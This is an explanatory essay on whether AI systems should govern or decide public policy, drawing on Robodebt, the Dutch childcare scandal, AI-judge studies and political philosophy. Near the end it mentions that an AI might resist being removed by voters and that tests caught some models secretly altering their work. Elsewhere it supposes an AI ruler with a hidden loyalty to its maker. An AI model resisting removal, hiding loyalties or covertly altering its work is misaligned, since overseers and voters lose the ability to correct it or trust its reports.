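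Water is similar. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres consume about 560 billion litres a year, including the water that power stations use to generate their electricity. That is well under a thousandth of the fresh water people consume worldwide, but a new data centre's water use matters a great deal to a farmer who relies on the same shrinking aquifer.

Suppose an AI system has to decide whether water from an aquifer goes to a farmer or a data centre. The system may have no stake in its own water supply, but the company that built it does, and so might a government that relies on that company's taxes. Coeckelbergh points out that companies also sell AI to the oil and gas industry to help it extract more. The AI industry already behaves like other concentrated interests that weaken environmental policy. Bloomberg reporters Birnbaum and Allison counted $275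 million in pledges from the industry towards the 2026 midterms, about twice what the cryptocurrency industry spent on congressional candidates in 2024.

AI could well save more energy than it uses, for example by running power grids more efficiently, but a government should not rely on an AI system's estimate of its own energy use and savings. People could keep decisions about data centres for themselves, which would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. They would still need engineers who can check the figures without relying on the same AI.

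## Whether AI would decide more fairly

People who expect AI to govern more fairly may mean that it would apply rules more evenly than officials do, or that it would choose better rules. The evidence for even treatment is fairly good, but a machine applies a bad rule as evenly as a good one, and this has done harm under two governments. The evidence for better rules is much thinner. An AI once designed a way of sharing money that most players preferred to the alternatives, but only after researchers had given it the goal of winning votes.

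### Judges and models on the same cases

In one experiment, 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent, and the judges responded to sympathy but hardly to precedent. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran ran the same experiment on GPT-4o, which followed precedent and ignored sympathy. Posner also tested judges and models on which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. The judges disagreed with each other and made some mistakes, while the models applied the rules consistently and without error, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

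*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) used records of arrests in New York City to simulate letting an algorithm decide who should wait for trial in jail. The algorithm could have jailed up to 42 per cent fewer people than judges did with no increase in crime, while also reducing racial disparities. A real court would probably gain less, because judges can ignore an algorithm's score, as judges in Kentucky came to do.

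Even treatment has a drawback in cases that the rules didn't foresee. Suppose a tenant pays the rent a day late because the bank's computers failed, and the lease allows eviction for any late payment. Many judges would look for a way to respect the lease without putting the tenant on the street. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared about 50,000 decisions by three language models, laypeople and legal professionals. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking them for reasons or giving them precedents made little difference. If such a system decided every eviction in a country, one sentence in its instructions could settle thousands of cases, and whoever wrote that sentence would have more influence than any judge.

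But a rigid machine may well be fairer than a person at some work, such as handling tax returns. A tax office probably shouldn't forgive a late return because the taxpayer writes a moving letter, and an official who can bend a rule for a stranger in trouble can also bend it for a cousin. Posner thinks rigidity suits judging less well. He told his audience that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked whether they would want law students as judges.

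An AI system can be consistent and still be wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 15 models answered questions on Colombian law correctly only 53.2 per cent of the time. Models learn from far more text about American law than about Colombian or Albanian law, so good results on American cases may be weak evidence of how well an AI judge would do in Bogotá or Tirana.

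Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three models graded legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models agreed with each other far more than the human experts did, but their grades followed a shared pattern that the experts' grades did not. Appealing a decision from one such model to another would therefore add little protection. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that models used as graders can also be inconsistent from one run to the next. A system that decides permits might therefore grant an application one day and refuse the same application the next.

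The law sometimes relies on disagreement among people. Legal rules often depend on what is "reasonable", and *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares people's and models' answers to 25 questions of this kind. People's answers varied widely, while the models' answers clustered together. Most of the differences between the two groups were moderate, but on a question about immigrant detention, a model's answer was higher than a person's in about 94 per cent of comparisons. A jury of twelve people reflects some of the public's disagreement, which would be lost if the jurors were twelve copies of one model.

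### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system called Robodebt to reclaim what it believed were welfare overpayments. The system took a person's yearly pay from tax records, divided it evenly over the fortnights in the period, and compared this average with the income the person had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher and the person could not explain why, the system raised a debt.

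Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, and for the other half had no job, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. If the employer's record covered the whole year, the system would spread the A$26,000 total evenly, treat the student as having earned A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, and demand back benefits to which the student had been entitled. The same calculation would not have created a false debt for someone on a steady salary. The formula was identical for everyone, but it produced false debts mainly for people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to need benefits.

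Staff had previously checked about 20,000 files a year and could ask employers for details. By late 2016 the system was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. The government now expected people to prove their earnings from up to five years earlier. When approving a settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the judge Murphy (2021) put the unlawful claims at A$1.763 billion or more against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each. The government had collected about A$751 million of that sum. A royal commission linked the scheme to at least three suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*.

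The software did cause some of the errors. A worker at the benefits agency warned that it sometimes counted the same income twice and included income that should not have counted. But the main failure was the rule officials chose, which treated an average as proof of a debt. They also made recipients disprove the debt and removed most of the staff who might have noticed mistakes. The pilot suggested that 60 per cent of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably wrong, according to extracts from the commission's report in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

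Some officials also hid the problem. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, but the proposal that went to a cabinet committee said there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the proposal, and that another, Serena Wilson, had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It called both cases serious corrupt conduct, but found too little admissible evidence for a prosecution. It cleared four others, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had authorised the proposal's development and later became prime minister. The scheme ran for more than two years after the Ombudsman concluded in 2017 that it was lawful.

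A supporter of AI rule could fairly reply that people told the lies, and that a capable AI would have spotted the flaw in the averaging at once. It probably would have, but the lawyers and staff spotted it too. The officials in charge cared mostly about the number of reviews completed and the money saved. An AI system with the same targets might have carried on despite the flaw, because false debts also counted as savings. In the end, the scheme saved nothing. Ministers had promoted it as a way to recover A$1.7 billion, but total redress reached about A$2.4 billion after a further settlement in 2025, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*.

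### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents pay for daycare and claim part of the cost back from the tax authority. From 2013 the authority used software to score how likely each claim was to be incorrect. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that applicants without Dutch nationality got higher risk scores. Officials penalised families on suspicion alone. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* reports that tens of thousands of parents had to repay money, in some cases more than €100,000, and that the great majority of the victims came from immigrant backgrounds.

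The software did more of the harm here than in Australia. It learned from experience, so its scores could change without anyone deciding they should, and it gave officials reviewing suspicious claims no reasons for the scores. Learning can also reinforce a bias that people put in. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign families claim the benefit, and 5 per cent of each group make a mistake. If officials check 100 of the Dutch families and 400 of the foreign ones, they will find about 5 mistakes in the first group and 20 in the second. A model trained only on the number of mistakes found in each group will rate foreign families as four times as risky and flag even more of them for checks. Deleting nationality from the data would not necessarily fix this, because the model could pick up a proxy for it, such as postcode.

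But people chose to use nationality, and people had made the penalties harsh. For years the tax authority and the courts read the law to mean that a family could lose the whole year's allowance over a small paperwork error. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) describes Chermaine Leysner, a student with three small children, who received a demand in 2012 for allowances going back to 2008. The tax authority introduced the risk model a year later, so the model cannot have caused the demand. An unbiased model would have spread suspicion more evenly between Dutch and foreign families, but those it flagged would still have faced ruin over small mistakes.

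The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the prime minister's party won the election two months later. People there are still arguing about such systems. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times (2026) reports.

### An AI that designed a rule for sharing money

In both scandals, the computer applied rules that people had written. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tested whether an AI could write a better rule.

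The experiment used a four-player game that lasts ten rounds. In each round, one player always receives 10 coins, and the other three receive between 2 and 10 each. Every player decides how many coins to keep and how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule then divides it among the players. If the rule splits the fund equally, a player gets back only 0.4 of a coin for each coin put in. So each player gains by keeping coins, although the four together would do better if everyone put in everything.

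Philosophers have defended several ways of dividing such a fund. Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of 10 coins, and the other three players each put in all 4 of theirs. The fund of 17 coins grows to 27.2. The table shows the payments under three rules. It also shows the share of real players, across all the starting amounts, who later voted for the AI's rule over each of them.

| Rule | Rich player gets | Each other player gets | Vote for the AI's rule against it |
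|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian: payment by coins put in | 8.0 | 6.4 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian: payment by the fraction of one's own coins put in | 3.9 | 7.8 | 54.5% |

Because the AI needed far more practice than it could get with real people, the researchers trained neural networks to imitate the choices of thousands of earlier players. These simulated players voted for whichever rule paid them more relative to what they had started with, and the AI adjusted its own rule over many simulated games to win more of their votes. New human players then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, and voted between the two. The more votes a rule got, the more likely the group was to play its last rounds, for real money, under that rule.

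The resulting rule was close to the liberal egalitarian one, but it paid almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins. It also did better than people given the same task. The researchers trained 61 former players for about an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won, but 63.3 per cent of players preferred the AI's rule. Training the AI on how people behave made a difference. A second AI, trained with purely self-interested simulated players, paid most of the money to the three poorer players. The rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, including the majority the rule was meant to please.

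The AI's rule narrowly beat the liberal egalitarian rule, and when the other players had only 2 coins each it got 47.4 per cent of the vote, a statistical tie. The game also leaves out much of what makes taxation hard. Luck decided who was rich, so nobody could claim to have earned a fortune or inherited a family farm. Players tried each rule for ten rounds before voting, which an electorate choosing between tax systems cannot do.

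The most important limit is that the researchers chose the AI's aim, which was to win votes. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with this aim could favour a majority at the expense of a minority. This risk mattered less in their game because the poorer players were the majority, but it would matter a great deal to a small religious or ethnic group. They say that their results do not support "AI government", and that elected people should decide whether to adopt a rule an AI has designed.

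### The leanings of current models

Nobody gives a general-purpose chatbot such a clear aim. If a government asked one to choose a policy, its answer would partly reflect political leanings it had picked up in training, and most models lean liberal. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models in role-played political scenarios, from -100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged about -8, but its answers varied so much that this could have been chance.

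*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models' political orientation shifted significantly with the language of the question. In Belgium, a ministry that asked in Dutch might get different policy advice from one that asked in French.

Most of these tests use questionnaires written for people, and a model's response to "taxes on the rich should rise" may not predict how it would draft a budget. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) also finds that larger models tend towards the libertarian left, but cautions that this does not prove each model has a stable ideology. Where to place the centre of the scale is a political choice, since a health policy that counts as left-wing in the United States may be ordinary in Denmark.

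A lean to the left is not unfair in itself, because elected governments lean too. But voters know which way a party leans before they choose it, while a ministry that picks a model may not notice that it is also picking the model's leanings. John Rizner, who works on legal software, makes a similar point about contract disputes in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, calling the choice of model "an exercise of legal judgment".

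Models can also treat individuals unequally, and not always in the direction people expect. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann et al., 2024) found that models were more likely to suggest convicting speakers of African American English and to match them with less prestigious jobs. By contrast, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men when a hiring test included realistic details, such as a description of the company. Interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent. Telling the models not to discriminate worked in a simpler version of the test but failed in the realistic one. A model could therefore pass a government's fairness check and still make unequal decisions when handling real cases.

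### Three policies and three standards

Even an AI that had none of these biases and predicted the effects of every policy perfectly would still need a standard for choosing between policies. Suppose a country has three regions with equal populations and incomes, and its budget can pay for only one policy. The table gives the yearly gain per person in each region.

| Policy | Coast | Plain | Mountains | Sum of the three | Smallest gain |
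|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigger port | €2,000 | €400 | €300 | €2,700 | €300 |
| Clinics everywhere | €700 | €600 | €600 | €1,900 | €600 |
| Farm subsidies | €200 | €800 | €800 | €1,800 | €200 |

If the government wants the largest total gain, as a utilitarian would, it should build the port. If it cares most about whoever ends up worst off, a standard associated with the philosopher John Rawls, it should build the clinics. If it holds a vote and people vote for their own gain, the plain and the mountains will choose the farm subsidies, which would beat either of the other policies by two to one. Even when working as designed, an AI trained to win votes, like the one Koster and colleagues built, would pick the subsidies, while one trained to raise national income would pick the port.

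A compromise still requires a choice about justice. The government might tell the AI to maximise the total as long as every region gains at least a certain amount. The AI will build the port if that minimum is €300, but only the clinics qualify if it is €400. The public may find the choice harder to notice when it takes the form of a number.

Better knowledge can sometimes remove the disagreement. Suppose the AI discovered that people in the mountains were so poor that they would still be the worst off under any of the three policies. Helping the worst off would then mean choosing the subsidies, which give the mountains the most. If an extra euro did three times as much good there as elsewhere, the subsidies would also produce the largest total, worth €3,400 against €3,300 for the port and €3,100 for the clinics. The subsidies would still win the vote, so all three standards would lead to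 the same choice. An AI could do a great deal of good by finding such cases, because people could then act without first settling what justice is.

When standards of fairness conflict, someone has to choose one before an AI can be just. Asking the AI to choose doesn't help, because people would need their own standard to judge whether it chose well. Who may make that choice is a question about self-government, which better forecasts cannot resolve.

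## Whether better results would justify giving up self-government

The evidence only partly supports the claim that AI would govern better than people do. AI can prevent some kinds of bribery, plan nature reserves well and apply rules evenly, but someone still has to choose its goals. Supporters of the outcome argument think better results would be enough to justify rule by AI. Their critics think a government also needs a right to rule, which good results alone can't supply.

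### The case for AI rule

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, builds the case from three premises:

1. A society should judge policies by its own fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to find out what those values are.
2. It should adopt the policies that do best by that standard.
3. AI is better than people at finding and carrying out the best policies in some areas of science, engineering and complex social and economic questions.

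Sætra provisionally concludes that society should give AI the power to find policies and put them into effect. Technocracy usually means rule by technical experts, but in his version people still choose society's goals and the AI works out how to reach them. He did not think the AI of 2020 could do this.

To set technical doubts aside, Sætra imagines a society that discovers a "magical decision box". People give it goals and limits, and it returns policies. In rigorous tests it beats human experts and makes no major errors, but nobody can find out how it works. He then answers five objections to letting such a system govern.

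| Objection | Sætra's reply |
|---|---|
| People need to take part in politics to live well | Few people take much part now, and a debate about basic values would be easier to join than one about policy details |
| People won't accept a government in which they have no part | They would still choose society's values, and could help to design the system |
| Computers should not make decisions that affect people's wellbeing | That would rule out even automatic braking in cars |
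| Nobody can follow the AI's reasoning | Politicians can't always follow their experts' reasoning either, and can judge both by results |
| Nobody is responsible for the AI's mistakes | The law could hold its makers responsible, or a human council that oversees it |

These replies hold only if people keep control of society's values, someone supervises the AI, and there is a backup if it fails. Sætra also admits that real AI differs from the box, because companies build it, most of them for profit.

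One weakness in the case is its assumption that people can choose the values first and leave the rest to the AI. Suppose parliament has told the AI to protect health and keep children in school, and a flu epidemic begins. Closing the schools for 20 days would save 200 lives, but a million pupils would each miss 20 days of lessons, which is 100,000 school days in total for each life saved. The goals conflict, and parliament has not said how to weigh them. It could have decided in advance how many school days to give up to save a life, but few members would know their answer until they faced the choice. Parliament would have to either decide every question of this kind itself, and so keep governing, or let the AI choose values as well as policies.

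Another defence of AI in government starts from the duties of officials. Anyone who makes decisions for a whole population ought to make them as well as reasonable effort allows, which includes choosing a good method. If an AI system provably made better decisions, officials who ignored it would fail in their duty. The philosopher Jason Brennan's "competence principle" supports this argument. It holds that a government presumably wrongs people when it takes away their liberty or property through an incompetent decision.

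Supporters of the duty argument rely on research into human error. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011) reports that Israeli judges granted about 65 per cent of parole requests just after a meal break, and that the rate then fell steadily until the next one. Critics replied that prisoners without lawyers tended to come last in each session, which may explain part of the pattern. A review of 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with statistical ones provides better evidence. The statistical methods did better in about half of the studies and roughly as well in most of the others. But researchers could check these predictions, such as diagnoses, whereas no later event will show whether a country was right to prefer cheaper fuel to cleaner air.

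Even if the duty argument succeeds, it gives AI much less power than Sætra's argument does. Officials would have to consult the AI and take its advice seriously, and only once the AI is ethically sound as well as accurate. A minister who reads the advice, disagrees and explains why in public has met this duty.

Many comparisons between AI rule and democracy mistakenly leave out democracies that take an AI's advice. On an invented scale of good government, democracy without AI might score 50, democracy with AI advice 70, and AI rule 80. Giving up self-government would then bring a gain of 10 points, not 30. The gain would be larger on issues where voters keep rejecting good advice.

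### Why knowing best is not a right to rule

Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, argues against rule by experts by comparing it to surgery. A surgeon may know that a patient needs an operation, but the surgeon's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Estlund asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The expert/boss fallacy, as he calls it, is to let expertise take the place of consent, which is tempting because most people have never consented to their government.

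Estlund's reason is that people can sensibly disagree about who the experts are. Suppose one religion is true and has clear lessons for politics. Its believers would know best, but that would not entitle them to rule people who sincerely doubt it. He thinks a justification for political power must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. He does not count some views as reasonable, such as the belief that one race has a right to rule the others.

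In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund accepts that the question "What makes you boss?" sometimes has a satisfactory answer. His main example is a jury. He thinks people should respect a properly reached verdict even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to convict the guilty and free the innocent, and reasonable people can all see that they do. Nobody would owe the same respect to a coin flip. Estlund thinks democracy has authority for similar reasons. It has to do better than chance in a way that reasonable people can recognise, but it need not be the most accurate method available.

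An AI ruler might pass this test more easily than human experts. If it had published 20 years of forecasts that anyone could check, a Catholic and an atheist could agree that it predicted unemployment better than the finance ministry did. They would have no such record to settle whether the state should fund embryo research. Testing could therefore answer much of Estlund's objection on questions of fact, but not of value.

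Brennan gives a different reply in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*. He argues that citizens have a right to competent rule, that universal suffrage violates it, and that only people with enough political knowledge should vote. He admits that some reasonable people would object, but thinks the present system is more unjust. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a blog post about the article, highlights his answer to the expert/boss charge. He claims that incompetent people have no right to rule others, not that knowledge gives anyone a right to rule.

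Brennan's argument supports rule by AI less than it seems to, because even if he has shown that ignorant voters should lose their power, he has not shown who should get it. His supporters could add that someone has to govern and that the least harmful candidate should do it, but they would then be relying on the outcome argument again.

A very capable AI would also raise a harder problem. Parents may overrule a small child who would otherwise make a serious mistake. If an AI were as much more capable than voters as parents are than a small child, why should it not be allowed to overrule them? Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, thinks defenders of democracy have to answer this question.

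Estlund argues in part that being much more capable than someone is not enough to justify taking over their decisions, because the person must also fall below some minimum of competence. A brilliant investor may not seize a competent adult's savings, however much faster they would grow. So a more capable AI does not by itself weaken voters' claim to govern, because it does not make them any less competent. But interfering with voters is easier to justify, because a bad vote harms other people, while a bad investment mostly harms the saver.

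*Authority and Expertise* raises a problem that remains even if everyone agrees who the experts are. An expert's authority is supposed to make up for the weaknesses of the people who obey, but it fails to do so if much the same weaknesses affect how they obey. Voters who are too ill-informed to choose between two tax plans may also be too ill-informed to choose between two AI systems, or to notice when a good one starts to go wrong. A supporter of AI rule could answer that results are easier to judge than plans, since patients can compare two surgeons' survival rates without knowing any surgery. That is true of clear, quick results, such as passport waiting times, but much less true of a pension reform that takes 40 years to show its effects.

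### Decisions that people cannot follow

Danaher argues that a legitimate government must let people take part in its decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. He holds this view even though he accepts that algorithms could recover more unpaid tax and, with care, might treat minorities more fairly than officials do.

Danaher gives the example of Amazon's warehouses. People used to put similar goods together, so anyone could learn where things were. Amazon's software instead puts each item wherever there is room, which wastes less space, but workers need a route from the software to find anything. They know what the system is for but can't follow how it works. Danaher fears that government could become like this. If a program picks out likely tax evaders, for example, citizens should in his view be able to examine and challenge the factors it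 uses, as well as know its purpose, because the state can force them to obey.

He doubts that human review would solve the problem. Citizens and judges would need experts to explain the system and would rarely feel confident enough to contradict them, so power would pass to the experts. Giving each citizen a personal AI to interpret the government's AI might not help either. In teams of people and chess computers, top players sometimes hurt their team by overruling the computer too often. Citizens might likewise get the best results by deferring to their assistants, and so stop making decisions themselves.

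Sætra replies that most people can't follow their present governments either. Danaher answers that an existing fault is no reason to accept a worse one. Sætra's argument requires only that AI rule be no harder to follow and better in other ways, which could well be true where an AI replaces an office whose methods no outsider understood. It is less likely where an AI replaces parliamentary debate, which reporters and voters can follow.

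*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* suggests that people may overestimate the problem of opacity, because many systems use simple methods and researchers have promising ways to explain the decisions of complex ones. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to breaches of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. Algorithms do not seem to have such duties as officials do, so he thinks critics need a different argument against rule by algorithm. But the people who hand decisions to an algorithm still have duties. If a minister can't tell a family why it lost its housing benefit, the minister has failed in a duty to that family, even if an algorithm made the decision.

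### Equality under a ruler that is not a person

In *Rule Over None II* (2014), the philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that democracy matters because of how it makes people relate to one another. The servants of a kind and wise master may lack nothing, but they must obey someone who does not have to obey them. If everyone has an equal say over the laws, nobody is in that position. Estlund's version concerns legal power. In a democracy, he argues, nobody has legal power over another person who lacks the same power in return.

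In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman doubts that this argument would work against an AI. He imagines an "algocrat" that has read everything ever digitised and rules by its own judgement of justice. It would not live among people or enjoy privileges at their expense, and people would all be equally powerless. Estlund similarly notes that deciding everything by coin flips would give people equal influence, because nobody would have any. He rejects coin flips because they do no better than chance, but that objection would not apply to an AI that governed well.

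The reply works only if no person controls the AI. If a few people can change its goals, they rank above everyone else, and Kolodny's objection applies to them. If nobody can, the objection is much weaker, but nobody can correct the AI's mistakes either. Giving all citizens an equal share in controlling the AI, through votes that can change or remove it, would avoid both problems. They would then have kept much of their self-government.

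### Someone to answer for mistakes

An AI may make it unclear who is to blame when a government fails. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's warning that responsibility for computer systems is hard to assign because many people help build them, everyone treats bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and developers refuse liability.

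Defenders of AI in government have a good reply about accountability. Making officials suffer for their errors does little for the public in itself; the benefit comes from preventing the next error. An AI could do this better than any politician, because correcting one copy could correct them all, while human governments often repeat their mistakes.

But an AI corrects only what someone counts as an error. If it closed a rural hospital, saved money and met its target for average waiting times, its records would show a success, even if villagers died on the way to a hospital in the city. Voters can punish a government for failures it never agreed to measure. People harmed by a decision may also want someone to explain it, and someone to lose office over it, whether or not that prevents the next mistake.

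Sætra's suggestions deal with part of this. A court could make the AI's maker pay for the harm, although a government that could not function without the company might hesitate to bankrupt it. An oversight council could answer to the public, but only for decisions it understood and could stop. A council with that much power would be governing, so voters would want to elect it.

### What democracy is for

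Lechterman argues that every plan to improve politics with AI depends on a view of what democracy is for. The physicist César Hidalgo has proposed giving each citizen a software agent that learns the citizen's opinions and negotiates laws with everyone else's. This plan assumes that politicians only pass on opinions, and overlooks their skill in bargaining and judgement. The writer Jamie Susskind imagines a "data democracy", in which governments learn what people want from their purchases, searches and travel as well as their votes. Someone who buys cigarettes every day might vote to ban them, and a system that gave more weight to the purchases than to the vote would get that person's wishes wrong. Both plans also leave little room for public debate, in which people sometimes change their minds.

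Lechterman says that if AI overcame its present faults and governed better, someone who values democracy only for its results would have to regard handing power to the algocrat as a moral duty. He thinks the objection from equality may also fail. The remaining objection is that people should be able to see the society they live in as their own work. Under the algocrat, they might get every law they would have wanted and still not feel that the society was their own.

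John Stuart Mill made a related objection to the perfect king in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). Even if such a ruler existed, he wrote, the result would be one man of "superhuman mental activity" managing the affairs of "a mentally passive people". He argued that people who never made decisions together would lose the ability to do so. Mill wanted to give educated people more than one vote, but he thought nearly everyone should have some share in government.

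It is hard to say how much these losses should count against better results. Lechterman expects that many people would accept them in exchange for a dramatic reduction in injustice. Estlund also doubts that democracy could be an absolute requirement. Refusing AI rule for the sake of self-government would be easy to defend if AI rule would raise incomes by 2 per cent, but hard to defend to people who would starve in a famine that only AI rule could prevent.

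Sætra agrees with Lechterman that defenders of democracy need to do more to make their case. According to a University of Oslo profile, he thinks people who care about human involvement in politics may need new and stronger arguments for it. He also warns that calling AI tools "democratic" too casually could weaken the idea of democracy.

### If voters choose the AI

If a surgeon's right to operate comes from the patient's consent and not from expertise alone, an AI might gain the right to govern by winning an election. Landa and Pevnick (2019) strengthen this argument by holding that a well-functioning representative democracy already produces rule by the knowledgeable and escapes the usual objections to epistocracy. Voters do not have to agree on who knows best, because an election settles who governs for now. On this reasoning, an AI that had won a fair election and had to win the next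 one to stay in power would have much the same claim to govern as any other government.

The comparison with a patient is limited because patients decide for themselves, while an election also binds the people who voted against the winner. Losers usually accept this because they can win next time. Consent also has to be informed. If the AI had a hidden loyalty to its maker, voters would not have consented to the ruler they got.

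A vote to install an AI permanently raises a different problem, because voters would be using self-government to end it. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argues that the law shouldn't enforce a contract in which people sell themselves into slavery, although he usually wants it to respect people's choices about their own lives. He writes that freedom can't require that a person be "free not to be free", because the reason for respecting people's choices is the value of their freedom, and this choice would end it.

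Living under an AI ruler need not resemble slavery. People might still choose their jobs, religion and friends, and lose only their power over the government. Mill also accepted that people constantly agree to limits on their freedom, but he doubted that any agreement, except one about money, should be impossible to withdraw from. His argument therefore counts against a permanent AI ruler, but not against one that people can dismiss.

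A permanent choice would also bind people who never made it. Suppose a country has ten million voters, seven million of them take part, and 3.6 million vote for an irremovable AI. If 2 per cent of voters die each year and young people replace them, about half of the original electorate will be left after 35 years. About 1.8 million of the ten million voters living under the AI's rule will then have voted for it. Thomas Jefferson raised this concern in a 1789 letter to James Madison, arguing that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that laws should expire after 19 years.

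A supporter of AI rule could answer that constitutions bind later generations too. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy. But that ban protects the power of later voters to choose their government, while permanent rule by AI would take that power away. Few democracies allow a simple majority to do whatever it likes, and a ban on ending elections is one of the easier limits to justify.

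Voters have approved rulers they could not later remove. In December 1851, less than three weeks after Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte seized power in France, about 7.4 million men voted to approve the coup and about 640,000 voted against it. A year later they voted to make him emperor, and he ruled until Prussia defeated and captured him in 1870. The 1851 vote took place amid arrests and censorship, so it is poor evidence of what free voters would choose, but it does show how a ruler can keep claiming authority from a single vote long after anyone can reverse it.

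Estlund's own theory could also be used to argue for AI rule. He thinks that people can be bound by an authority they never agreed to if it would have been wrong to refuse. In a country without courts, for example, it would be wrong to refuse a fair jury system. A supporter of AI rule could say that it would also be wrong to refuse a ruler that would save many thousands of lives. But Estlund requires that the merits of the arrangement be recognisable from all reasonable points of view. An AI might meet this condition on saving lives but not on religion or abortion, so the argument would at most justify letting it manage some subjects.

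Whether people can remove the AI therefore matters more than whether they elected it. A legal right to remove it isn't enough. If 51 per cent of voters can install an AI but removing it takes two-thirds, 34 per cent can keep it in power. A government may have lost the staff who could do the AI's work, which would leave voters unable to dismiss it in practice. Voters also need news and advice that the AI doesn't control, or they may never learn that they have a reason to dismiss it.

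Voters' acceptance may fade even if the AI governs well. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy in the sociological sense, in which people doubt that those in power hold it rightfully. He compares this with social media platforms, which made it far easier to publish and reach an audience, though people still asked why a few companies should set the rules for speech. An election would show who gave the AI its power, but it would not give people reasons for particular decisions or a way to challenge them, which Abiri thinks they also need.

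### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI company leaders argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions over to AI. Axios reported on November 25, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees expect people to hand decisions over to superintelligent AI and think people should do so in many cases. It also quoted earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about leaving life-critical decisions to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, both said that humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic.

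Amodei called the suggestion that he wants people to surrender their free will "absurd". According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), he said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Anthropic added that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, and Axios stood by its story.

The view that Axios attributes to some employees is closest to the outcome argument. But expecting people to hand over decisions is different from wanting them to, and the phrase "in many cases" allows for exceptions. Someone could hold this view and still insist that voters be able to take the decisions back, a position close to Sætra's.

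Amodei drew a line between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car. The line is clear for a car, because the passenger chooses the destination and parliament makes the traffic laws. It is less clear for a system that ranks applicants for housing. Each ranking is a task, but a government that delegated a thousand such tasks might have little left to decide. Danaher fears that algocracy, or rule by algorithm, will arrive this way. Anthropic's training matters because voters can remove an AI only if it doesn't resist, but training can't guarantee that it won't, since Anthropic's own tests have caught some models secretly altering their work.

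Altman and Wang are closest to the defenders of self-government, but "humans in charge" doesn't specify which humans. If three executives directed the AI systems that ran every ministry, humans would be in charge and Kolodny's objection would still apply in full. Neither Altman nor Wang necessarily wants this. All three companies are also competing to sell AI, and each gains if the public trusts it more than the others.

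## Ways to use AI in government while people keep the decision

Many of the gains that supporters expect from AI rule come from reading, counting and predicting, which software can do while people keep the decision. For example, a council can act on a program's warning about a rigged tender without letting the program award the contract. Cambridgeshire residents who discussed AI in local government judged projects partly by whether the AI would support human judgement, according to ai@cam (2026), the University of Cambridge's AI programme.

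Even when people formally keep the final decision, control can pass to whoever builds the system or words the question, especially if few people check the result.

### Drafting common ground

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind tested the Habermas Machine, which writes statements that people with opposing views can accept. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate, and published the results in 2024. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

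1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
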